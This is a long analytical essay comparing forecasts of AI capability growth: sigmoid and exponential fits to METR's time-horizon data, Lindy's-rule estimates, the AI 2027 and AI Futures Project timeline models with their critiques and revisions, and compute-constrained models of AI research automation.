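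h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The factor b covers what a model gains from its size, its data and ordinary training. The factor r covers reasoning and applies only to models trained to reason. Both are sigmoids, and Ge and colleagues multiply them because they think reasoning adds a lot only when the base model is strong. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, two months after the first reasoning model came out, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after the paper. On this account, gains from base models leveled off when making them bigger became too expensive, and gains from reasoning took over soon enough that the two S-curves together looked like a single exponential.

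### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Two groups fitted the same kind of curve to much the same data but got inflections far apart because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR's trend line minimises the squared error in the horizon's logarithm.

METR estimated a time horizon of 173 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the newest model, and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. When errors are measured in minutes, a curve that misses the newest model's horizon by 10% has a squared error of about 300, roughly ten times the squared error of 29 from a curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of zero. If the errors are measured in logarithms instead, a 10% miss produces the same squared error for every model, and a tenfold miss produces one roughly 500 times as large.

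Data from before 2024 therefore had almost no effect on the sigmoid fit. The last four models rose from 94 minutes to 173 in seven months, which is close to a straight line in minutes, and a sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection. But a curve with a ceiling of 206 minutes and an inflection in June 2025 can only reach 173 by November if it is very steep. Its early stretch has to double about every 2.3 months, three times as fast as METR's long-run trend, and the curve therefore puts GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at a few seconds. A fit in logarithms has to match the slower doubling of the early years, and compared with that pace the 2025 models show no slowdown.

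The paper reports a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. This gap does not settle which curve is better, because the sigmoid was chosen to minimise this error, while METR's line minimises a different quantity. The sigmoid also has three parameters to the exponential's two, and both errors were measured on the same data used to fit the curves. The typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes, both small next to METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max alone, which ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

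Another row of the same comparison shows that the score depends little on the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues also fitted their two-technology model with exponentials in place of sigmoids. That model includes METR's curve as a special case (set γ₂ to zero), so it could have scored 340 or better. It scored 2,875 because they fitted it by maximising the likelihood of the task results instead of minimising the error in minutes. They acknowledge that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair.

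### The models that came afterwards

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, which omits the model. It was the first result at odds with the forecast. Its horizon on the older tasks was 289 minutes, or 1.4 times the sigmoid's ceiling, but the uncertainty interval ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours, so this one model didn't refute the curve.

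Claude Opus 4.6 appears to have exceeded the forecast's ceiling. METR added it on 20 February 2026 with a time horizon of about 12 hours, three and a half times the ceiling. METR's new tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same amount gives 5.3 hours, which is only the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Cotra also counts 19 software tasks in the suite that should take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By November, GPT-6 Astra had raised the record to about a work week, nearly twelve times the original ceiling.

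The second curve was harder to prove wrong because it stays close to METR's long-run line until early July 2026. For the first half of the year, it predicted much the same as the exponential it was meant to replace. But after 6 June 2026 the reasoning and base sigmoids can each at most double, so the horizon can never reach four times its value on that date. If the curve follows the long-run trend from 173 minutes, that value is just under six hours and the limit is under 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours is above that limit. The new tasks make this comparison rough too, but the second curve now also looks too low.

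### Estimating a ceiling before the curve bends

A more careful fit would not have found the right ceiling either. Let E be the exponential that a logistic curve follows at the start, and K its ceiling. The logistic formula then reduces to

1/h = 1/E + 1/K, so h/E = 1 − h/K

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it first resembles by a percentage equal to how much of its ceiling it has reached, and this gap is the only information in the data about where the ceiling is. At 1% of the ceiling, the curve is 1% below the exponential. At 10% it is 10% below, and at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is 50% below.

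Suppose the horizon is one hour and the true ceiling is ten, so the gap is 10%. If we can measure the gap only to within five percentage points either way, the ceiling could be anywhere from 6.7 hours to 20. If we can measure it only to within ten points, the range is five hours to infinity. If the true ceiling is instead two hours, the curve is at its inflection, and the same five-point error leaves a range of only 1.8 to 2.2 hours. These ranges all assume that we know E, the early doubling time. In practice we have to estimate E from the same data, and a slightly longer estimate can hide a small gap completely.

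*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) estimated how far off a fitted ceiling can be by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling was below 20% with 90% confidence. Time horizon estimates are much less accurate than that. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the newer tasks still runs from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, and the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered would shift any fitted ceiling by a factor of 2.3.

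The condition about covering half the curve is also circular, because nobody can tell how much of the curve the data cover without knowing the ceiling. By Ge and colleagues' own fit, their data covered 84% of the curve, but if the true ceiling is above 40 hours, the data covered at most about 7%.

Fitting errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) warns, after 22 years of fitting two or three logistic curves a day, that every fitting program has this bias. The fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisy data make this worse. Modis recommends fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from weighting recent points heavily. Even so, Modis's forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. The remedy isn't guaranteed to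 work for AI, because the fit that gave a ceiling of three and a half hours used squared error in minutes, which also weights recent points heavily.

All this also weakens confident forecasts of exponential growth. With the horizon at 40 hours, a ceiling of 1,000 hours would make today's gap from an exponential only 4%, too small for any existing measurement to detect. The absence of a visible slowdown is therefore decent evidence against a ceiling just above the current record, but almost no evidence against one five doublings higher.

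### Alexander's reply and the Lindy rule

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, ranked the paper first in a list of premature sigmoids, meaning forecasts that put the levelling-off of a trend too early. Forecasts of solar power came second. The World Energy Outlook repeatedly predicted that the pace of new installations was about to level off, but deployment kept growing at the same rate. Third were the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which kept showing the decline easing soon after the projection date while actual rates continued to fall. Alexander accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, and that South Korea's birth rate may just have done so, but he criticizes people who assume that the flattening will start when they make their forecast.

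These cases show that experts can make this mistake for a long time, but Alexander picked them because the forecasts were wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often forecasts of levelling off fail. The same essay includes a counterexample, the airspeed record, where a well-timed forecast of a plateau would have been correct.

For trends that nobody understands, Alexander proposes a default called Lindy's law, by which a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The mathematics behind it is short. Assume that you have come across the trend at a random moment in its life, with every moment equally likely. If the trend is a years old, the probability that it ends within the next x years is

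P = x / (a + x)

Dating the current era of AI from 2019 makes it seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches one half at x = a, another seven years. (Alexander calls seven years the average, but it is the median. The average under this formula is infinite.)

The answer depends heavily on a. Alexander says that AI has improved dramatically since at least 2017, though most people start from 2019. But the essay also says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's trend has changed shape since then. Replying to Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, Korenblit fitted a line with one bend and found that the bend came in early 2024, with much faster growth afterward. This line fitted only slightly better than a straight one. The count could also start in September 2024, when the first reasoning model came out. In the last two columns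 below, the forecast period starts in November 2026 instead of May, and the question is whether the trend ends before the dates when the plain exponential, starting from 40 hours, reaches one work-month and 125 work-years.

| Start of the trend | Ends within two years of May 2026 | Ends before July 2027 (one month) | Ends before September 2030 (125 years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 18% | 6% | 29% |
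| February 2019 (GPT-2) | 22% | 7% | 33% |
| Early 2024 (bend in METR's trend) | 46% | 18% | 57% |
| September 2024 (first reasoning model) | 54% | 22% | 63% |

Applied literally, then, the rule gives a probability closer to 50% than to 22%. That is the chance that the trend changes in either direction, and the change in 2024 was a speed-up, so Alexander's critics and I would be wrong to read it as a 50% chance of a plateau.

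The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People write about a trend once it is conspicuous, which may be late in the trend. We also know something about what drives AI progress, since it depends on chips, power and money, which people can count. Alexander agrees that a model of those inputs is better than the rule, and asks anyone who predicts a plateau either to produce such a model or to explain why the default rule doesn't apply. Some forecasters have since predicted a slowdown based on limits on computing power, which is a better kind of argument than pointing to a bend in fifteen data points.

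### Growth as a series of S-curves

Alexander is a little unfair to treat the paper as a failed forecast. Ge and colleagues write that they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast themselves. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say that the data alone can't rule out either view, which Moss's four equally good fits support. But they are less cautious elsewhere. In their conclusion they argue that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear", and for the version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they changed the title from a question to an assertion, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

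The idea behind the second curve is the part that has lasted. The paper proves a theorem about a product of several equally steep sigmoids whose inflections are evenly spaced. Before the first inflection, the product grows exponentially. Between the first and the last, it grows more and more slowly, and after the last it stays within a factor of four of its ceiling. Growth slows because the growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and each factor stops contributing once it has levelled off. If four technologies together double the horizon every 4 months, three double it every 5.3 months, two every 8 and the last one every 16.

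Progress from a fixed set of such technologies can therefore only slow down. Steady exponential growth requires a new technology each time an old one runs out, and a speed-up like the one in 2024 requires new ones to arrive even faster. Ge and colleagues conclude that METR's extrapolation depends on further breakthroughs. That conclusion would hold even if both of their fitted curves were off by a factor of a hundred.

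It is not necessarily a bad bet. Modis describes marketers who objected that a competitor might launch a powerful new product and spoil the forecast. When asked, they said this had happened many times in the period covered by the data, so Modis told them that such launches were already part of the trend. METR could give the same reply, since its data include the arrival of reasoning models. This reply fails if breakthroughs become rarer or more expensive, as they did in aviation. According to Alexander, the airspeed record passed through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

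The claim about breakthroughs is hard to test because any burst of growth can be credited to a breakthrough after the fact. A rough count of doublings still shows which conclusions depend on it. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4o, a leading model from before reasoning, at 9.2 minutes. A horizon of 40 hours is eight doublings above that, so reasoning and whatever came with it have supplied at most about eight. Going from 40 hours to one month would take two more, which existing methods might deliver before their gains level off. A horizon of 125 work-years is between twelve and thirteen doublings above 40 hours, and on Ge and colleagues' view, reaching it probably requires at least one more advance as large as reasoning.

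## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's forecasts

Ge and colleagues used METR's data to argue that progress would level off. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast built on the same data, assumes that progress may speed up instead. It describes month by month how AI could take over coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. Its co-author Alexander is the blogger who later listed the premature sigmoids. The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind the scenario, considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its median dates were somewhat later.

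The date for automated coding is a mixed claim, and the project has since changed the trend, the threshold and the date several times.

### A trend with a built-in end date

The original model forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland set it at 10 years to allow for the limitations of METR's tests. They gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth (each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before), about the same to exponential growth, and 10% to slower growth.

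Like the superexponential curve in the worked example, this one becomes infinite after T / (1 − r), which is 45 months when T is 4.5 months and r is 0.9. This time doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold. The pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) that a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years would still give a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

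| Curve and starting horizon | Months to 1.5 months of work | Months to 10 years of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, from 15 minutes | 44.9 | 73.3 |
| Superexponential, from 15 minutes | 29.3 | 36.9 |
| Exponential, from 15 nanoseconds | 206 | 234 |
| Superexponential, from 15 nanoseconds | 44.6 | 44.8 |

These figures leave out the model's other adjustments, but a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds and still got a median of 2035, with the most likely date in mid-2026.

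The AI Futures Project replied that this test misuses the curve. Doublings get easier because the AI gets more capable, so each doubling time depends on the horizon at that point, and a test that lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds needs 196 months for its first doubling, and the limit date is 163 years away.

That resolves the problem with the nanoseconds, but it doesn't help with measurement error. If METR's horizons are all too high by the same factor, the observed doubling time is still 4.5 months and the limit is still 45 months away. Naam reports that the horizons in AI 2027 are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real research work. If this is purely an error in the level, correcting it delays Jurkovic's threshold by 31 months on the exponential curve but by only 8 on the superexponential.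 Someone who accepts the superexponential curve can ignore much of the dispute about what the tests measure. The forecast then depends mainly on the doubling time and the 10% cut in that time with each doubling. With a 5% cut the limit is 90 months away, and with 15% it is 30. The original model used exactly 10% in every simulation.

### What titotal's critique changed

titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. They fitted almost equally well, and better than the curves in the forecast. One shortened each doubling by 8.4% and became infinite by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then. Moss later found the same problem with more models and better statistics. The authors accepted the point and said that this part of the critique would have been at home on their own blog.

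titotal also found a mistake in how the model accounts for AI speeding up research. Let x be the fraction of the way from early 2025 to the superhuman coder. With Lifland's values, the code multiplied the speed of software research by

1.1^(1 − x) · 8.5^x

which gives 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. For dates before the start, x is negative and the factor soon drops below 1, as if primitive AI had made researchers slower than no AI at all. titotal's reconstruction for 2022 gave about 0.6. The authors called this a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1:

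1 + 0.1^(1 − x) · 7.5^x

Halfway to the superhuman coder, the first formula gives a speed-up factor of 3.06 and the corrected one gives 1.87. These speed-ups made even the curve labelled "exponential" superexponential in calendar time.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second method, which first estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks. They fitted a logistic curve to the scores, but set its ceiling themselves, at a third above the best human score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out barely above the scores AI had already reached, which titotal didn't believe either. The simulation used dates that the forecasters entered by hand, not the fitted curve. Lifland said that the fit had informed those dates, but both forecasters' most likely dates were about half a year earlier than the fit's.

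The project paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Fixing those errors pushed back the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections and improvements, including some prompted by another critic, moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The AI Futures Project kept the superexponential curve, saying it had explained the curve badly and should have given it more than 45% probability. Its main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a finite amount of progress can only produce an infinite horizon if the horizon grows faster than exponentially at some point. It also argues that long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over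 from one long task to another. Doubling the horizon from one month to two should therefore be easier than doubling it from one day to two.

titotal rejects both arguments. METR counts how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a human, so a very capable AI could still fail more often as tasks get longer and have a finite horizon. As for planning, titotal thinks an amateur can do a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long one takes real experience, and AI has far fewer examples of such work to learn from.

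Even if the argument from infinite horizons is right about the end of the curve, it doesn't settle where the curve begins to bend. The authors consider it conceivable but unlikely that growth stays exponential until shortly before the limit. Lifland guessed that growth becomes clearly superexponential somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. The longest measured horizon, about a work week, has only just reached the start of that range. Lifland also estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what the estimates implied, and concluded that a constant percentage cut from one doubling to the next is too aggressive for short horizons.

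### The AI Futures Model and its most sensitive parameter

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a replacement model at the end of December. The new model divides future AI progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends when the company has an Automated Coder (AC) and would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In the second, AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best human's research taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself, first becoming at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task (TED-AI) and then becoming superintelligent.

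With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth in both models, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller boost to research from AIs that can't yet automate coding fully, partly because the old model had ignored the rising difficulty of further software improvements. Slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, and so did the need for computing power to run experiments. Revised parameters, mostly for the horizon trend, added the remaining year. Most of the delay therefore came from better modelling of causes, which the authors say changed their views more than new data did.

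The first stage still relied on METR's time horizon, which in both models grows with effective compute rather than directly with time. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before, where d is the "doubling difficulty growth factor". If d is 1, every doubling takes the same number of tenfold increases, and the growth is called exponential. Growth is superexponential if d is below 1 and slower than exponential if d is above 1. Lifland's median for d was 0.92.

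Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), reports that changing d alone can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. One reason is the number of doublings involved. Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years for the Automated Coder, roughly 14 doublings above the models of the time. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months, the project's median then, and effective compute grows steadily, the whole climb takes

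5.5 · (1 − d¹⁴) / (1 − d) months

| d | Months for 14 doublings | Date, counting from January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 26 | March 2028 |
| 0.92 | 47 | December 2029 |
| 1.00 | 77 | June 2032 |
| 1.10 | 154 | October 2038 |

In the AI Futures Model, computing power also grows more slowly after 2030, which delays the late dates further. If effective compute grew at half its earlier rate from January 2030 onward, the last date in the table would move from 2038 to 2047, while the first two wouldn't move. A small change in d therefore compounds over 14 doublings, and slower compute growth further delays any crossing pushed into the 2030s.

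Kokotajlo ran a similar test on the full model. Replacing the superexponential with an exponential moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, but using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. Moss's equally good fits show that METR's data can't determine d. Kwa distrusts the forecast for this reason, and thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to determine d.

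The model also uses a logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate. The curve levels off at 105% by default, a number Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. The ceiling has to be above 100%, because at exactly 100% some coding would always remain for humans and the Automated Coder would never arrive. The project defends this by arguing that permanent human superiority at some coding tasks is unrealistic. But the choice of 105% affects the forecast date. Going from half the ceiling to full automation takes about 1.5 times as much progress with a ceiling of 101% as with 105%, and about 2.3 times as much with 100.1%.

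### From 2030 back to 2027

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was 2030, a year later than the model's output, and Lifland's was mid-2032. Both then moved slightly earlier, to late 2029 and early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland.

The update attributes the shift partly to a faster trend on METR's new task suite, which new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up with. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simplified sum above, with d at 0.92, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 13 months and the lower threshold by another two. These two changes account for most of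 the shift without any change in the shape of the curve.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the project's own scenario. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before counting any speedup from automated research.

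In August the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon, partly because people disagreed so strongly about d. One was the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which it gave the most weight, was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo assumed that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

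This forecast is much less sensitive to the assumed shape of the curve, because the threshold is only about four doublings away instead of 14. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, reaching the threshold would take 15 months, and if each took 10% longer, it would take 25. With the time-horizon method, the same assumptions gave 26 and 154 months.

But the starting level of uplift is now less certain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound on current uplift. That figure came from a METR study that METR thought was biased downward. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions, an uplift of 1.04 gives 44 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13.

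All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters called a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. They also admitted that they might have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. In their forecast update less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Lifland and colleagues all now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of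 arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

### How far the November methods agree

Lifland and colleagues reached their new date by several routes.

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research taste | Recent rate of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
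| Labor uplift | Self-reported uplift, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation share | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Growth in the extra uplift from each point, in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Feedback from AI to AI research, assuming it is strong enough to accelerate without more hardware | Sometime in 2027 |
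| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The choice between a straight line and an exponential makes little difference to these results because the threshold is close, like the work-month in the worked example. The methods agree that the milestone is near, but their forecasts range from February 2027, about three months after the update, to mid-2028, about 20 months after it, so the longest wait is over six times the shortest.

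None of the methods tests what happens if progress slows before the milestone. The AI Futures Model does include slow simulations, but selecting only those that already show a 1.7-fold acceleration probably removes most of them. The problem is clearest for the automation share, which can't rise above 100%. If AI's share of research tasks rises from 50% to 73% in six months, a straight line reaches 100% seven months later. A logistic curve through the same two points takes 12 more months to reach 95% and 22 to reach 99%, and never reaches 100%. If the last few percent of tasks hold up the rest, the date depends heavily on which curve is right.

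The methods also share much of their evidence. The filtered model takes METR's estimate as an input, the ECI method depends on the recent rise in uplift that the estimate implies, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their forecast. An error in that estimate would therefore shift several of the dates together. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative.

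The labor-uplift and automation-share methods rely less on METR's estimate. The first gives mid-2028 and the second late 2027, both at the later end of the range. Lifland and colleagues caution that self-reports may exaggerate the uplift, but they also think an exponential may be too conservative, and neither method accounts for research speeding up as AI takes over more of it.

February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table. The filter treats the 1.7-fold acceleration as known and keeps only the simulations that match it, which are rare and have unusually aggressive settings. If the original model was trustworthy, the 4% chance it gave that acceleration is a reason to doubt the measurement. Raising that chance to 50% would take evidence 24 times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it isn't. The estimate is probably not that strong, since METR says it could plausibly be 1.3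 or 3. If the original model was wrong, selecting a few of its simulations doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

The project's past revisions are a better guide to the uncertainty than the spread between methods. In December 2025, improvements to the model moved the forecast by three to five years with little new data. In November 2026, one report moved Kokotajlo's median by a year or more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the latest change but gives the Superhuman AI Researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, because small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates lead to large differences in dates. Barring a deliberate slowdown, Mowshowitz would still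 be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### If progress stalls in 2027

The table compares a six-month standstill from January 2027 with a permanent drop to half the pace each method assumes. The permanent drop has more effect on the later dates.

| Original date | After a six-month stall | At half speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2027 | August 2027 | April 2027 |
| July 2027 | January 2028 | Early 2028 |
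| September 2027 | March 2028 | Mid-2028 |
| December 2027 | June 2028 | Late 2028 |
| Mid-2028 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |

With either change, only the filtered model's date stays in 2027, and a year-long stall pushes that date past 2027 too. The claim that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 therefore holds only if there is very little delay, but the claim that it will arrive before 2030 holds in all of these cases.

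In December 2025, Kokotajlo still thought progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because spending on reinforcement learning couldn't keep growing so fast. By November progress had accelerated instead, and according to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

A permanent stall prevents the milestone only if it begins before AI matches the best human researchers. In the filtered model's median case, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment. On those figures, the stall would have to begin before AI improves on that level by a factor of four. The project also cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with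 checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. If designing evaluations is closer to the judgment that research requires, AI is further below the best researchers than the filtered model assumes, and a stall could begin after more progress and still prevent the milestone.

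## Two forecasts that assume slower growth in computing power

The last table tested a date by halving the pace of progress in 2027, but it gave no reason for the slowdown. The most likely reason is a shortage of computing power, or compute. Leading AI companies have been increasing their compute several-fold each year, and sooner or later they will run short of chips, electricity or money. Two models of the consequences seem to disagree. In one, slower compute growth delays a milestone by about seven years. The other assumes a slowdown after 2029 and still forecasts that AI will do 99% of AI research in 2032.

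### If horizons grow in proportion to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two straight lines on a logarithmic chart. From 2019 to 2025 METR's time horizon grew at a steady rate, and so did the compute that OpenAI used for training and experiments. The paper argues that one caused the other. It assumes that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

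Y = F(A · C)

Here C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. A second equation, which comes from the economics of innovation, describes how the algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experiments outrun the difficulty of finding ideas, algorithms improve faster, which raises A and pulls the fraction back down. Growth settles at the point where the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast:

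growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The horizon and compute both grew steadily, so ε must have been constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite a figure of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. On those numbers, ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8 with unchanged algorithms, and by 7.7 once the algorithms have benefited from ten times the experiments. If compute's growth rate halves, so does the horizon's.

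The equation for algorithms has no term for researchers, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs speed up AI progress by improving software without any growth in hardware. In their model, adding a million automated researchers without extra compute for experiments would not speed up algorithmic progress. The forecast therefore applies only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins.

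Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes built with the same algorithms. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope should be the same in both. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. But the line bends down slightly at the top, and they don't consider two families decisive. If the bend is real, the slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

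The forecast uses OpenAI's own compute projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and then assumes that growth continues at its 2029–2030 rate. Compute therefore grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and much more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives about seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter and so has further to grow when the slowdown begins.

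The two delays fit a piecewise curve whose doubling time lengthens in early 2028 from 7 months to about 28. On the old trend, the ratio between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons puts the 80% milestone about a year after the 50% one. The 80% milestone is delayed by three more years than the 50% one, so that year of progress must take four years. OpenAI's compute would then be growing only about 1.35-fold a year. AI chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so spending would be almost flat.

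If progress continues at its recent pace, the seven-year delay no longer applies to that milestone. The 50% horizon would reach one month in July 2027. The 80% horizon, if it is now about 12 hours, would reach one month in January 2028, just as the slowdown begins. The slowdown would still delay more distant milestones. If the doubling time quadruples in January 2028, a 125-year horizon would arrive in September 2038 instead of September 2030.

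Proportional growth also looks doubtful as a general rule. Under that rule, compute growth would have had to rise from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold a year for the horizon's doubling time to fall from 7 months to 3.6. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI in November 2026. With cheaper chips, their compute would grow about fivefold and fourfold a year, which should give doubling times of five to six months. The comparison is loose, since METR changed its tasks and company spending includes compute for serving customers. But something other than the amount of compute has probably helped shorten the doubling time, whether new training methods or AI's own contribution to research, which the model leaves out.

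### Kwa's eight-parameter model

AI's own contribution is central to Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026. It reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight and has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (log(C · S) − log E_hac))

S is software efficiency, like A in the other model, and S′ is how fast it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

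In the second equation, C · S is effective compute, and E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. Automation follows the logistic curve σ as the logarithm of effective compute rises, and v sets how steep the curve is. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes an e^(1/v)-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the increase is between 4.5-fold and 67-fold.

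The term L / (1 − f) represents human labor concentrated on the tasks that AI can't do. Kwa assumes that AI does its own share fast enough never to delay the people. If AI does 50% of the tasks, the same staff can finish the other half in half the time, a 2-fold speed-up of the work that humans limit. The speed-up is 10-fold at 90% automation and 100-fold at 99%, so the step from 90% to 99% adds far more than the first 50% did.

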